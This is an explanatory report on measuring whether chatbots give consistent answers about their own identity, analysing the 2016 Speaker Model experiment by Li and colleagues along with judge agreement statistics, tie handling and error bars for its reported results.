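# Testing Whether a Chatbot Gives Consistent Answers About Its Own Identity

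## Why chatbots contradict themselves, and what a consistency test measures

Every chatbot presents a character to its users, whether or not its developers planned one. Researchers call this character a persona. It consists of background facts, such as a home town or an age, along with a way of speaking and a style of interaction. A chatbot has persona consistency when its statements about itself don't contradict one another or a description supplied in advance. Some early neural chatbots had almost no persona consistency.

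*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) includes a table of replies from one such system, a neural network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The system replied that it lived in Los Angeles when asked "Where do you live now?" and in Madrid when asked "In which city do you live now?" It answered "In which country do you live now?" with "England, you?" It gave its age as 16 when asked "How old are you?" and 18 when asked "What's your age?"

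Some replies in the table contradict each other, because nobody can live in Los Angeles, Madrid and England at once or be both 16 and 18. Two other replies, that the speaker was born in Canada and grew up in Texas, are compatible with each other and with living in England now. A consistency test therefore needs question pairs, meaning two questions about the same speaker whose answers constrain each other.

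### The likeliest reply to each question

The system behind the table was a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads a message word by word and produces a reply the same way. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the replies that people in the data wrote. To answer a new message M, the program searches for the reply R with the highest p(R | M), the probability of the reply given the message. This expression has no term for the speaker, and the model pooled Twitter data from about 74,000 people. Li and colleagues call the result "a consensus response", meaning the reply most common across all the speakers in the training data.

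An invented example shows how pooling produces contradictions. Suppose the data contain 100 speakers. Forty live in England (12 in London, 10 in Manchester, 9 in Leeds and 9 in Liverpool), 35 in the United States (20 in Chicago and 15 in Los Angeles) and 25 in Canada (14 in Toronto and 11 in Montreal). Asked which country it lives in, the model answers England, which has the highest probability at 0.40. Asked which city, it answers Chicago, which has the highest probability at 0.20, because the speakers in England are spread over four cities and none of those cities has as many speakers as Chicago. Each answer is the best single guess about someone drawn from the pool, but no one in the pool lives in both England and Chicago.

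Picking replies at random, in proportion to their probability, would not prevent this. Each reply would be drawn independently, so the two would agree only when both draws gave the same country. The probability of that is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, so the model would contradict itself about two times in three. Li and colleagues give the example of a speaker named Rob, whom their improved model groups with people who often mention England. A model with some representation of Rob will favour England as his country, whereas a model without one will favour the United States if more of the training data points there.

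Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, had run into the same problem a year earlier at Google. Their model learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles, predicting each line from the line before it. Subtitles don't record which character is speaking, so this model also had no single speaker to learn from. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Vinyals and Le wrote that the model sometimes gave inconsistent answers to questions that were "not identical but semantically similar", which they expected from such a simple model and data set. They also thought the lack of a coherent personality would make it hard for the system to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

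The same model could look quite coherent for a while. In another sample conversation, it answered as a woman named Julia, born on July 20th, 1977. Hardly any of those answers could have contradicted another, so casual conversation is a poor way to find contradictions.

### From pooled speakers to assigned identities

Both papers predate current chatbots. Developers now establish a chatbot's identity in two ways before the user types anything.

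A chatbot's answers about its identity can depend on its system prompt, a text that the developer places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language page that reproduces one such prompt, includes the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." A model given that sentence doesn't have to guess its name from patterns in its training data.

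Training can also leave a chatbot prone to contradicting itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe how a model's first round of training, on a very large body of text, leaves it able to play many characters, and how later rounds teach it to play one, the helpful AI assistant. In three models, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks how far the model is in that role. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as something else. Some conversations had a similar effect without this intervention, especially those that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings or involved an emotionally vulnerable user. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

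Contradictions have become rarer and harder to provoke, though the evidence is uneven. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a test that asked several models to choose between two situations. Each choice appeared 30 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied. Every model departed from its own majority answer less than 24% of the time, and the newest did so 8% of the time. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models on who had built them. It assumed that models could handle the direct question, so it embedded the question in stories, puzzles and pictures. Some models almost never named the wrong developer, while others did so in most conversations. In two model families, the errors fell steeply from one version to the next.

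Progress of this kind seems to reach only the facts that someone has deliberately specified. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times each, and scored stability by summing the squared shares of each distinct answer. Ten identical answers score 1, and a split of seven to three scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Stability on these questions correlated negatively with overall benchmark score, so the generally stronger models tended to answer them less consistently. This is not very surprising, since developers don't give assistants a favourite ice cream, and when nothing fixes the answer, the model again draws from a pool of possible answers.

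Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They collected 30 answers from Google's Gemini to each of 12 questions and measured how much the core claims differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Answers varied least for questions with a checkable solution (0.105), more for open philosophical questions (0.192), and most for questions about the model's own experience (0.343). Each group had only four questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences between the groups are large.

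### Truth, fidelity and coherence

A test of what a chatbot says about itself can measure three different things, and researchers do not always say which one they mean to measure.

Truth means that a reply matches the facts. Checking it requires ground truth, the independently known correct answer, which Krishna and Jain had because the developer of each model is on record. Fidelity means that a reply matches a profile, a written list of facts that the chatbot is to treat as true of itself. The profile may describe an invented person, in which case replies can still be tested for fidelity, but truth hardly applies. Coherence means that the replies agree with one another.

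Suppose a chatbot imitates a real woman who lives in Manchester, but her profile mistakenly lists her home as Leeds.

| Country given | City given | True? | Faithful to the profile? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Manchester | Yes | No | Yes |
| England | Leeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Madrid | No | No | Yes |
| England | Chicago | No | No | No |

To fill in the last column, a judge needs to know that Chicago is not in England, but does not need to know anything about the woman. This is the main advantage of measuring coherence, and it allowed Li and colleagues in 2016 to test their model with 24 question pairs about Twitter users the judges did not know.

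Two true statements about the same person at the same moment cannot contradict each other, so a contradiction proves that at least one reply is false, without showing which. Coherence is therefore necessary for truth but not sufficient, as the Madrid row shows. The same reasoning applies to fidelity, provided the profile does not contradict itself. *PICon* (2026), a test of chatbots that play people, uses "internal consistency" for coherence, "external consistency" for agreement with real-world facts, and "retest consistency" for stability when the same question is repeated.

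Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same person at the same moment. Someone who gives two different addresses may have moved between answers. Similarly, the model answering in a chat can change. According to the prompt for Claude Opus 5, a user can switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier messages naming a different model may still be accurate. A judge who saw only the transcript would mark a contradiction even though both statements were true.

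Chatbots that score well on coherence without having much of a persona are more troublesome for a tester. The easiest way for a chatbot to do this is to evade questions, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing. Another way is to give consensus answers. A footnote in the 2016 paper describes "I'm not pregnant" as an excellent consensus answer to the question of whether one is pregnant. It is true of most people and fits nearly anything else a speaker might say, whereas "I'm pregnant" fits only if the speaker has also answered that she is a woman. A model that always gives the most common answer can therefore get through many question pairs with less risk of contradicting itself than a model that commits to a specific identity.

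Current models still give something like the consensus answer when describing themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared six models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did, for example when a user disputed an answer and asked the model to reconsider. When the question included the specific test item, the pooled answers of the other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did. Such self-descriptions may be coherent and still carry no information about the particular model. Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose assessment of Claude Mythos Preview appears in the system card, found that the model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but that among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted what it would choose to do.

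### Agreement between judges

Judges can disagree about whether two replies contradict each other. If a speaker claims to have been born in Canada and to be "from" England, one judge may see a contradiction and another may not. Studies therefore have two or more judges label the same items and report how often they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same label.

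Raw agreement flatters judges when one label is much commoner than the other. If nearly all pairs of replies are consistent, two people who tick "consistent" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, at the rates that judge actually used. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, cite the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are high and values below 0.4 indicate discord.

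In an invented example, two judges label 100 pairs of replies. Both call 91 pairs consistent and 1 contradictory. Each judge also calls 4 pairs contradictory that the other calls consistent. They agree on 92 pairs, so p_o = 0.92. Each judge uses "consistent" 95 times and "contradictory" 5 times, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each judge had used the two labels equally often, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

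Statisticians disagree about how to interpret a result like 0.16. Zec and colleagues regard it as a fault in the statistic. In their own data, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and kappa was 0.042 despite raw agreement of 0.842. They recommend an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.881. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which three language models had to flag a feature that hardly any answer contained. It treats the low kappa as informative because the models did not agree on which answers to flag.

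The second reading is better for consistency tests because contradiction is the rare label and also what the test is meant to detect. The two invented judges flagged nine pairs between them and both flagged only one of those, yet their AC1 agreement score would be 0.91.

Kappa's weakness here is that a few items can change it a lot. If the same two judges had still flagged five pairs each but agreed on three contradictions instead of one, raw agreement would have risen only from 92% to 96%, while kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.58. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures. A study of contradictions should report both, along with the number of pairs each judge flagged.

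## The 2016 Twitter experiment: 24 question pairs about unknown speakers

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the contradictions by giving the network a representation of who was speaking. Their Speaker Model adds a vector, or list of numbers, for each Twitter user to a sequence-to-sequence network, which uses the vector at every step of writing a reply. They compared it with a baseline that lacks these vectors to see whether the vectors made a speaker's answers agree with one another more often.

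### One vector per speaker

The training data came from six months of Twitter conversations, starting in January 2012. Li and colleagues kept only users who had taken part in between 60 and 300 conversational exchanges, which left 74,003 people and 24,725,711 snippets. Each snippet contains a reply, the message it answered and whatever came before that. This is about 334 snippets per user, but the paper gives 164 as the largest number of conversational turns for any user and does not explain the discrepancy.

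The data identified the writer of each reply only by an ID, without labels for age, sex or home town, so the network had to infer such traits from how each person talked. Training took about a month on one graphics processor.

At each word of a reply, the network combines h, a running summary of the message and the reply so far, with e, a vector for the current word, and v, the vector for the speaker. It multiplies all three by a table of learned weights, W, and the multiplication splits into three parts:

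W · [h, e, v] = W_h h + W_e e + W_v v

The result determines what the network keeps in its summary, and therefore which word is likely to come next. The baseline has only the first two parts. The third is the same at every word of every reply by a given speaker, so it consistently makes words that suit that speaker more likely.

An invented example shows how much a speaker's vector can change an answer. Suppose that after the words "I live in", the network gives "England" a score of 1.0 and "America" a score of 1.4. To turn scores into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. With only these two options, England has a probability of 0.40 and America 0.60. If a speaker's vector adds 1.0 to England's score, England's probability rises to 0.65 and the answer changes. In the real network, the speaker's vector passes through several layers,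 so its effect is less direct than simple addition.

The same arrangement lets the model answer for a user who was never asked where they live. Whenever the network predicts a user's next word badly, training adjusts both that user's vector and the weights that all users share. People who write alike receive similar adjustments, so their vectors end up close together. Li and colleagues imagine two users who sound distinctly British. One was asked "Where do you live?" and replied "in the UK", while the other was never asked. Training on that reply makes the model more likely to produce "the UK" for any user with a nearby vector, including the second user. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey co-written by two of the paper's authors, compares this to the vectors that networks learn for words.

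A borrowed answer is a guess and can be wrong, since someone can sound British and live in Spain. But it has a good chance of agreeing with the answer about the city, because the same speaker vector influences both. Nothing else connects the two answers, because the formula for a reply includes the message and the speaker's vector but not the speaker's earlier replies.

Both systems also had a safeguard against evasion. Each produced a long list of candidate replies and then ranked them by

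log p(R | M, v) + λ log p(M | R) + γ |R|

where M and R are again the message and the reply, |R| is the length of the reply, and λ and γ are weights that Li and colleagues tuned on separate data. The baseline used the same formula without v. The middle term measures how well the message could be guessed from the reply. "I don't know" could follow almost any question, so it scores poorly there. Without this term, either system could have looked consistent by saying very little.

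The vectors changed the answers. Li and colleagues picked ten speakers at random and had the model answer "Where is your hometown?" for each of them. The replies included Manchester, Liverpool, Texas and LA, whereas the baseline's only reply was "I was born in Canada." When asked what they had eaten for dinner, the model answered "spag bol" for three of the ten, which fits the paper's remark that British users seem to be over-represented in the data. The ranking did not remove every evasive answer, since the model gave one speaker's home town as "My hometown." These replies also don't show whether the speaker given Liverpool as a home town really came from there.

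### Why nobody could check the facts

The judges could not tell whether a reply was true of the speaker. They were crowd workers, recruited online and paid per task, and Li and colleagues did not expect them to know or look up facts about private individuals on Twitter. There was also no written profile to compare the replies with. Everything the model had learned about a speaker was in the vector, a list of numbers, and no single number in it can be read as a fact such as "lives in Liverpool".

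The paper does not discuss other ways of finding the facts. The objections given here to three alternatives are this report's own analysis, based largely on other studies.

The researchers could have asked the users themselves, but the conversations were four years old by the time the paper appeared in 2016. A user who tweeted at 16 would have been about 20 and might have moved. The request would also have surprised many users. In a survey of 268 Twitter users by Fiesler and Proferes, 62% did not know that researchers sometimes used their tweets (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Fiesler and Proferes also mention a journalist who traced a tweet quoted in a research paper and contacted its writer, who had not heard of the study.

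Asking the real person works better when researchers recruit people first and build the imitations afterwards. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults and interviewed each for about two hours. A language model then had to predict each person's answers to a long-running social survey. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so even the real person's answers are an imperfect standard for judging an imitation. The problem is smaller for a question such as "Where are you from?", because most people know their home town better than their opinions.

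In the same study, always choosing the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, nearly as often as simulations that knew only a person's demographic details (60.4%). Simulations that had both the interview and other survey answers reached 72.8%. These figures measure how closely the answers match a particular person's, not whether they are coherent with one another.

Searching the users' posts would have been slow and often fruitless. In *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart* (2011), Hecht, Hong and colleagues examined the location field in 10,000 Twitter profiles and found that 34% contained no real location. Some users had left it blank and others had written things like "Jupiter". Age is even harder to find. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) found an age in the profile descriptions of just 0.2% of the users it studied.

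Judges could have guessed from the tweets instead, but their guesses would have been too rough. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, ran an online game in which thousands of people guessed the age and sex of Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets. Regular players were wrong about age by 5.8 years on average. Averaging everyone's guesses only reduced the error to 4.8 years, which is still too large to tell whether a speaker is 16 or 18. The majority guessed sex correctly for 84% of users.

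In 2016, a determined search could sometimes find facts about private individuals. To get the correct answers for their game, Nguyen and colleagues had annotators label more than 3,000 people using tweets, Twitter profiles, and Facebook and LinkedIn pages. But the annotators looked for only two facts about each person, whereas 24 question pairs can require up to 48, including what the person eats. Searching would also have favoured facts that people had tweeted, some of which the model might have seen in training. The test would then have partly measured memory, and would have missed the borrowed answers that make the Speaker Model interesting.

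Software can now do much of the searching. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave language models only usernames on X, as Twitter is now called, and the models inferred age, gender, social class and politics with reasonable accuracy. However, the age bands were so wide that 16 and 18 fell into the same one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also link pseudonymous accounts to real identities automatically. A researcher repeating the 2016 experiment could therefore learn more about the speakers, but would be investigating people who never agreed to take part. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that companies restrict demographic inference in public products.

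Using only celebrities would have let the judges draw on what they already knew. They might know where a singer lives, but probably not whether she eats beef or what she studied. The bigger problem is that the Speaker Model was meant for anyone with enough tweets, and a test on a few famous people would reveal little about the other 74,000 users.

For another part of the paper, Li and colleagues trained models on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters whose lives many judges would have known well. They assessed those models with automatic measures and sample replies, and ran the human test only on the Twitter models. They could have run it on the characters too, but it would have measured how well a model can imitate someone the judges already know.

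### Four replies on a screen

Li and colleagues instead had the judges compare a speaker's answers with each other. They wrote 24 question pairs and collected 20 pairs of replies to each from the Speaker Model, for a total of 480, along with the corresponding replies from the baseline.

Versions of the paper differ on how the 20 were chosen. One describes 20 randomly sampled personas for each question pair, while another, along with Jiwei Li's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), refers to "the top 20 pairs of outputs". If "top" means the most probable or most frequent replies, the judges saw the model's more typical answers, and the results might not hold for a speaker with an unusual vector, a problem that random sampling would avoid.

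Each screen showed four replies, two from the Speaker Model and two from the baseline, and the judge decided which system was more consistent. Five judges rated each item, for a total of 2,400 judgements if nobody skipped any. The two systems appeared in random positions, so a judge who tended to prefer whichever came first would not systematically favour either system.

This kind of comparison is easy to make because the judge doesn't have to set a threshold for how much inconsistency is too much. If the Speaker Model answers "England" and "London" and the baseline answers "England" and "Madrid", the Speaker Model wins. But it can also win when both systems contradict themselves, if its contradiction is milder. The judgements therefore show which system was more consistent, but not how many contradictions either produced.

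The baseline's replies probably varied very little, because a system with no speaker vector has the same top-ranked reply to a question for every speaker. If Li and colleagues used top-ranked replies for random personas, then all 20 comparisons for a question pair compared replies for different speakers with the same pair of baseline replies. One chance contradiction or agreement in the baseline would then have counted 20 times, so the 480 items would contain far fewer than 480 independent pieces of evidence about the baseline.

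### What one answer rules out

The paper gives two of the question pairs as examples. One is "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" The answers "England" and "London" are consistent, while "UK" and "Chicago" are not. The other is "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?" The answer "vegan" is consistent with "absolutely not" and contradicts "I love beef".

Judging the first pair requires some knowledge of geography. The city answer nearly determines the country, but the country leaves many cities possible. A judge also has to know which places contain others. "London" is consistent with both "England" and "UK", but it contradicts "Scotland", even though both places are in the UK. Some combinations remain uncertain however much the judge knows. "Canada" and "London" can be consistent, although they look contradictory, because there is a London in Ontario.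 Answering "England" for the country and "a small town" for the city rules out very little.

The food questions require knowing what words mean rather than where places are. Beef is meat, which neither vegans nor vegetarians eat, so a speaker who is either one can't answer "yes" to the question about beef. A speaker who is neither could answer either way, since plenty of people avoid beef but eat chicken.

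"I love beef" also requires the judge to interpret a little. Taken literally, it is compatible with being vegan, since people can love a food they have given up. It contradicts "vegan" only because it answers "Do you eat beef?", where people would take it as a yes. A judge who saw the replies without the questions might reasonably call them consistent.

The two pairs also differ in how easily they expose a model that has no persona. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of speakers call themselves vegan or vegetarian and 70% say they eat beef. A model that drew each answer independently would contradict itself in only 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of cases. In the earlier invented example of speakers from three countries, independent draws for country and city clashed about 65% of the time. On questions like those about food, a system with no persona will usually look as consistent to the judges as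 one that has a persona. A set of 24 pairs is therefore a harder test if more of them resemble the country and city pair.

### Judging User 1 and User 2

Besides the judged comparison, Li and colleagues print the Speaker Model's answers to eight questions for two arbitrarily selected users. User 1's answers don't conflict. This speaker comes from England, lives in London, took business studies and is 18 both times they are asked about their age. But the answers would also suit a great many of the British users in the data, so they don't show that the model had captured this particular person.

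User 2 is more interesting:

| Questions | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| City now; country now | "I live in Jakarta."; "I live in Indonesia." | Consistent |
| Home town; country now | "I live in Indonesia."; "I live in Indonesia." | Consistent, though the first reply doesn't name a town |
| Home town; where from | "I live in Indonesia."; "England, you?" | Probably a contradiction |
| Major; subject studied in college | "Business, you?"; "Psychology, you?" | Probably a contradiction |
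| How old; what age | "I'm 18."; "I'm 16." | Contradiction |

User 2's answers, Jakarta and Indonesia, are the best evidence in the table that the vector works as intended. The baseline answered the same two questions with Madrid and England. To get both answers right for User 2, the model had to avoid the places that dominate its data and give a city and country that matched.

The ages allow no such charity. The two questions mean the same thing, so a judge needs no outside knowledge to see the contradiction.

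The two subjects are harder to judge because "What is your major?" asks about the present and "What did you study in college?" asks about the past, so the speaker may have changed subject. In Britain, "college" also often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds, and someone could easily study psychology there and business at university. Most judges would probably still mark the answers as contradictory, as Li and colleagues do.

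Whether "England" conflicts with the reply about the home town depends on how one reads that reply. Asked "Where is your hometown?", the model replied "I live in Indonesia." If this means that the speaker's home town is in Indonesia, it conflicts with "England". If it means only that the speaker lives there, User 2 is an English person living in Jakarta, and all four replies about places are consistent. Real users do describe themselves this way. Hecht and colleagues found that 2.6% of profiles listed more than one location, often a home and a current residence.

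Li and colleagues count two contradictions, the age and the major, and don't mention England. A stricter judge would count three in the same eight replies, and a more generous one only the ages. The paper describes no rule for such cases, so each crowd worker had to decide alone.

User 2's stray answer about England, "England, you?", is word for word what the baseline replied to "Where are you from?" On that question, patterns from the whole pool of speakers seem to have outweighed the speaker's vector. Li and colleagues describe their model as a trade-off between a persona-specific system and a general conversational one, and User 2's answers show some of each. In the version of the baseline's replies printed in Li's thesis, the general system is more consistent than User 2 on two question pairs, giving its age as 16 both times and its subject as psychology both times.

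## What the 2016 scores show, and two ways they were reported

Li and colleagues had up to 2,400 judgements, which they summarised differently in different versions of their work. In the paper they presented at a conference in Berlin in August 2016, the Speaker Model won 56.7% of the cases that had a winner. Li's doctoral thesis and another version of the paper instead give a 34.68% gain in consistency.

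### From five scores to one verdict

In the conference version, each judge gave a score from −2 to 2. A 2 meant the Speaker Model was more consistent than the baseline, a 1 that it was somewhat more consistent, and a 0 that the two were tied. Negative scores favoured the baseline in the same way. Li and colleagues averaged the five judges' scores for each item and sorted the averages into five bins of equal width. The scale spans 4 points, so each bin is 0.8 points wide.

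| Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1.2 | Baseline more consistent |
| −1.2 to −0.4 | Baseline somewhat more consistent |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | Tie |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | Speaker Model somewhat more consistent |
| 1.2 to 2 | Speaker Model more consistent |

Suppose five judges give one item the scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 1 / 5 = 0.2, which counts as a tie, although two judges preferred the Speaker Model and only one preferred the baseline. If the scores are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 4 / 5 = 0.8, and the Speaker Model is rated somewhat more consistent. A clear win takes an average above 1.2, or a total of at least 7 out of 10. Some averages, such as 0.4 and 1.2, fall on the border between two bins, and the paper does not explain which bin they belong to.

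Li and colleagues then discarded the ties. The Speaker Model won 56.7% of the remaining cases, clearly or somewhat, which leaves 43.3% for the baseline. The Speaker Model's clear wins were 6.1%, and the baseline's were 1.6%. If all these percentages refer to the same cases, more than nine in ten wins were only "somewhat" better.

### The same comparison as a gain of 34.68%

The thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, describes a different calculation. A system received 1.0 from each judge who found it much more consistent, 0.5 from each who found it mostly more consistent, and nothing otherwise, so five judges could give it at most 5.0. The scores 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give the Speaker Model 2.0 points and the baseline none. The scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1 would give the Speaker Model 1.0 and the baseline 0.5, so an item that the conference version would have discarded as a tie still counts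 in the Speaker Model's favour.

Li also weighted the results by how often each pair of replies occurred. If the model answered "England" and "London" for 300 speakers but "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" for only 3, the first pair would presumably count a hundred times as much. This weighting moves the result towards the most common personas. It also suggests that the "top 20" outputs in the thesis were the most frequent ones. If so, the two accounts are based on different sets of replies.

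The Speaker Model's mean score was 1.33 and the baseline's was 0.99, a gain of about 34%. Li's figure of 34.68% presumably comes from the unrounded scores. The Speaker Model earned 1.33 of the two systems' combined 2.32 points per item, or 57.3%, which is almost the same as the 56.7% in the conference version. The two accounts therefore report an advantage of about the same size and differ mainly in how they express it.

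| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean score, out of 5 | 1.33 − 0.99 | 0.34 points |
| Share of cases with a winner | As reported | 56.7% |
| Additional wins relative to the baseline | 56.7 / 43.3 | 31% more |
| Relative gain in mean score | As reported | 34.68% |
| Clear wins relative to the baseline | 6.1 / 1.6 | 3.8 times as many |

All of these calculations are legitimate. The relative ones sound larger because they divide by the baseline's low score of 0.99 out of 5. A reader who sees only "34.68%" might well think the Speaker Model contradicted itself a third less often, which neither version claims.

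### Where the ties went

The conference version does not give the number of ties, but its percentages narrow it down. The 6.1% figure cannot be a share of all 480 cases, since 29 cases would be 6.0% and 30 would be 6.25%, so the percentages must refer to a smaller total. If all three have the same denominator and each case counts once, that total is from 245 to 446, which leaves between 34 and 235 ties.

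*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, a 2020 paper on ranking chatbots, sets out two ways to score wins. One is wins / (wins + losses), as in the 2016 paper. The other is wins / (wins + losses + ties). A third method gives each system half a win for every tie. The choice matters much more if there were many ties:

| | Fewest ties | Most ties |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker Model wins | 253 | 139 |
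| Baseline wins | 193 | 106 |
| Ties | 34 | 235 |
| Speaker Model's share, ties dropped | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Speaker Model's share of all 480 | 52.7% | 29.0% |
| Speaker Model's share, ties split equally | 56.3% | 53.4% |

In the right-hand column, the commonest verdict is that neither system was more consistent, and nothing in the figure of 56.7% would reveal it.

Two studies disagree about whether a tie shows that two systems are equally good. Both used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties made up 11.4% of votes for a typical pair of models but 21.1% where the two were closely matched. Dropping ties therefore makes close contests look more decisive than they are. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no link between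 ties and how close two models' ratings were. They found that ties were about a third more likely when the question was very easy or highly objective.

The questions in the 2016 test were mostly easy and factual, so many ties may have come from pairs that both systems could handle. Dropping those ties is reasonable for finding out which system is better, but it is a poor choice for measuring how often users would notice a difference.

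### Only 24 question pairs

Even a system with no real advantage will sometimes win more than half its comparisons by luck. The usual way to allow for this is the standard error, which estimates how much a percentage would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with fresh cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a proportion p measured on n independent cases:

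standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.567 and n = 480, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 52.3% to 61.1%. With 240 cases, slightly fewer than the smallest total that fits the published percentages, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from 50.4% to 63.0%. Both intervals exclude 50%, though the second does so by only 0.4 points.

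The experiment was also rather small for detecting an advantage of this size. Lee estimates that a study needs about 2.63 / δ² untied judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference, where δ is the distance from 50%. For δ = 0.067, that is about 586 judgements, more than the 480 items Li and colleagues had before dropping ties.

These calculations treat every case as independent, but the 20 cases from the same question pair were not. The baseline probably repeated itself, and a question that was easy for the Speaker Model with one speaker was probably easy with others too. Miller notes that in language model tests generally, several answers to one question are not independent draws. Allowing for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only a tenth on another.

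The size of the correction depends on how similar the cases within a group are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula for it, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If there were no ties, m would be 20. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would then be 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, and the 480 cases would carry as much information as 166 independent ones. The standard error would grow by a factor of √2.9 to 3.9 points, and the interval would widen to between 49.2% and 64.2%. The interval would include 50% for any correlation above about 0.07. If all 20 cases for each question pair always had the same result, there would be only 24 independent observations and the standard error would be 10 points.

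This matters less if the only interest is in these 24 question pairs. But the claim of interest is that the Speaker Model is more consistent about itself in general, and the sample for that claim is only 24 question pairs. *GYROval* notes that even error estimates designed for grouped data tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, warns against using the standard formulas at all with fewer than a few hundred data points.

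The clear wins look more impressive but rest on very few cases. If 245 cases had a winner, 6.1% and 1.6% correspond to 15 and 4 clear wins; if 446 did, to 27 and 7. One question pair supplied 20 items, so at the lower total, all 15 of the Speaker Model's clear wins could have come from that one pair if it happened to suit the model.

Li and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between the judges, and averaging the scores hides disagreement. The result is a tie if all five judges give 0, but also if two give 2, two give −2 and one gives 0. In the second case, four of the five judges saw a large difference but disagreed about its direction.

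The number of clear wins doesn't show whether the judges agreed. If five people clicked at random, using all five scores equally often, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sets of scores. In 112 of those, or 3.6%, either system would reach a total of at least 7. If an average of exactly 1.2 also counts as a clear win, the share rises to 8.1%. Between 4.0% and 7.1% of the 480 items were actually clear wins, which is no higher than random clicking might give. But random clicking would have divided the clear wins about equally, and the Speaker Model got nearly four times as many as the baseline. The judgements therefore probably contained some signal, but it's impossible to tell how much without the individual scores.

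### Better than the baseline, but how good?

Even a perfectly precise 56.7% would not measure how often either system contradicted itself. Suppose judges prefer a system only when its two replies agree and the other system's replies contradict each other. If the Speaker Model contradicts itself 10% of the time and the baseline 12.7%, and the contradictions are independent, the Speaker Model wins 0.90 × 0.127 = 11.4% of cases and loses 0.10 × 0.873 = 8.7%. That gives it 57% of the cases with a winner. Now suppose both systems are far less reliable, with the Speaker Model contradicting itself 80% of the time and the baseline 84%. The Speaker Model wins 0.20 × 0.84 = 16.8% of cases and loses 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8%, which again gives it 57% of the cases with a winner.

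The ties don't help to separate the two situations, because Li's thesis defines a tie as a case where the systems are "equally consistent or inconsistent", so a tie could mean two good pairs of answers or two bad ones.

There is still a good argument for relative scoring. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users can vote that one answer is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad. They looked only at models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month and averaged 17% over the whole period. The stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend in 2024. People's standards had risen but their preferences between two answers had not changed, so absolute scores from different years may not be comparable.

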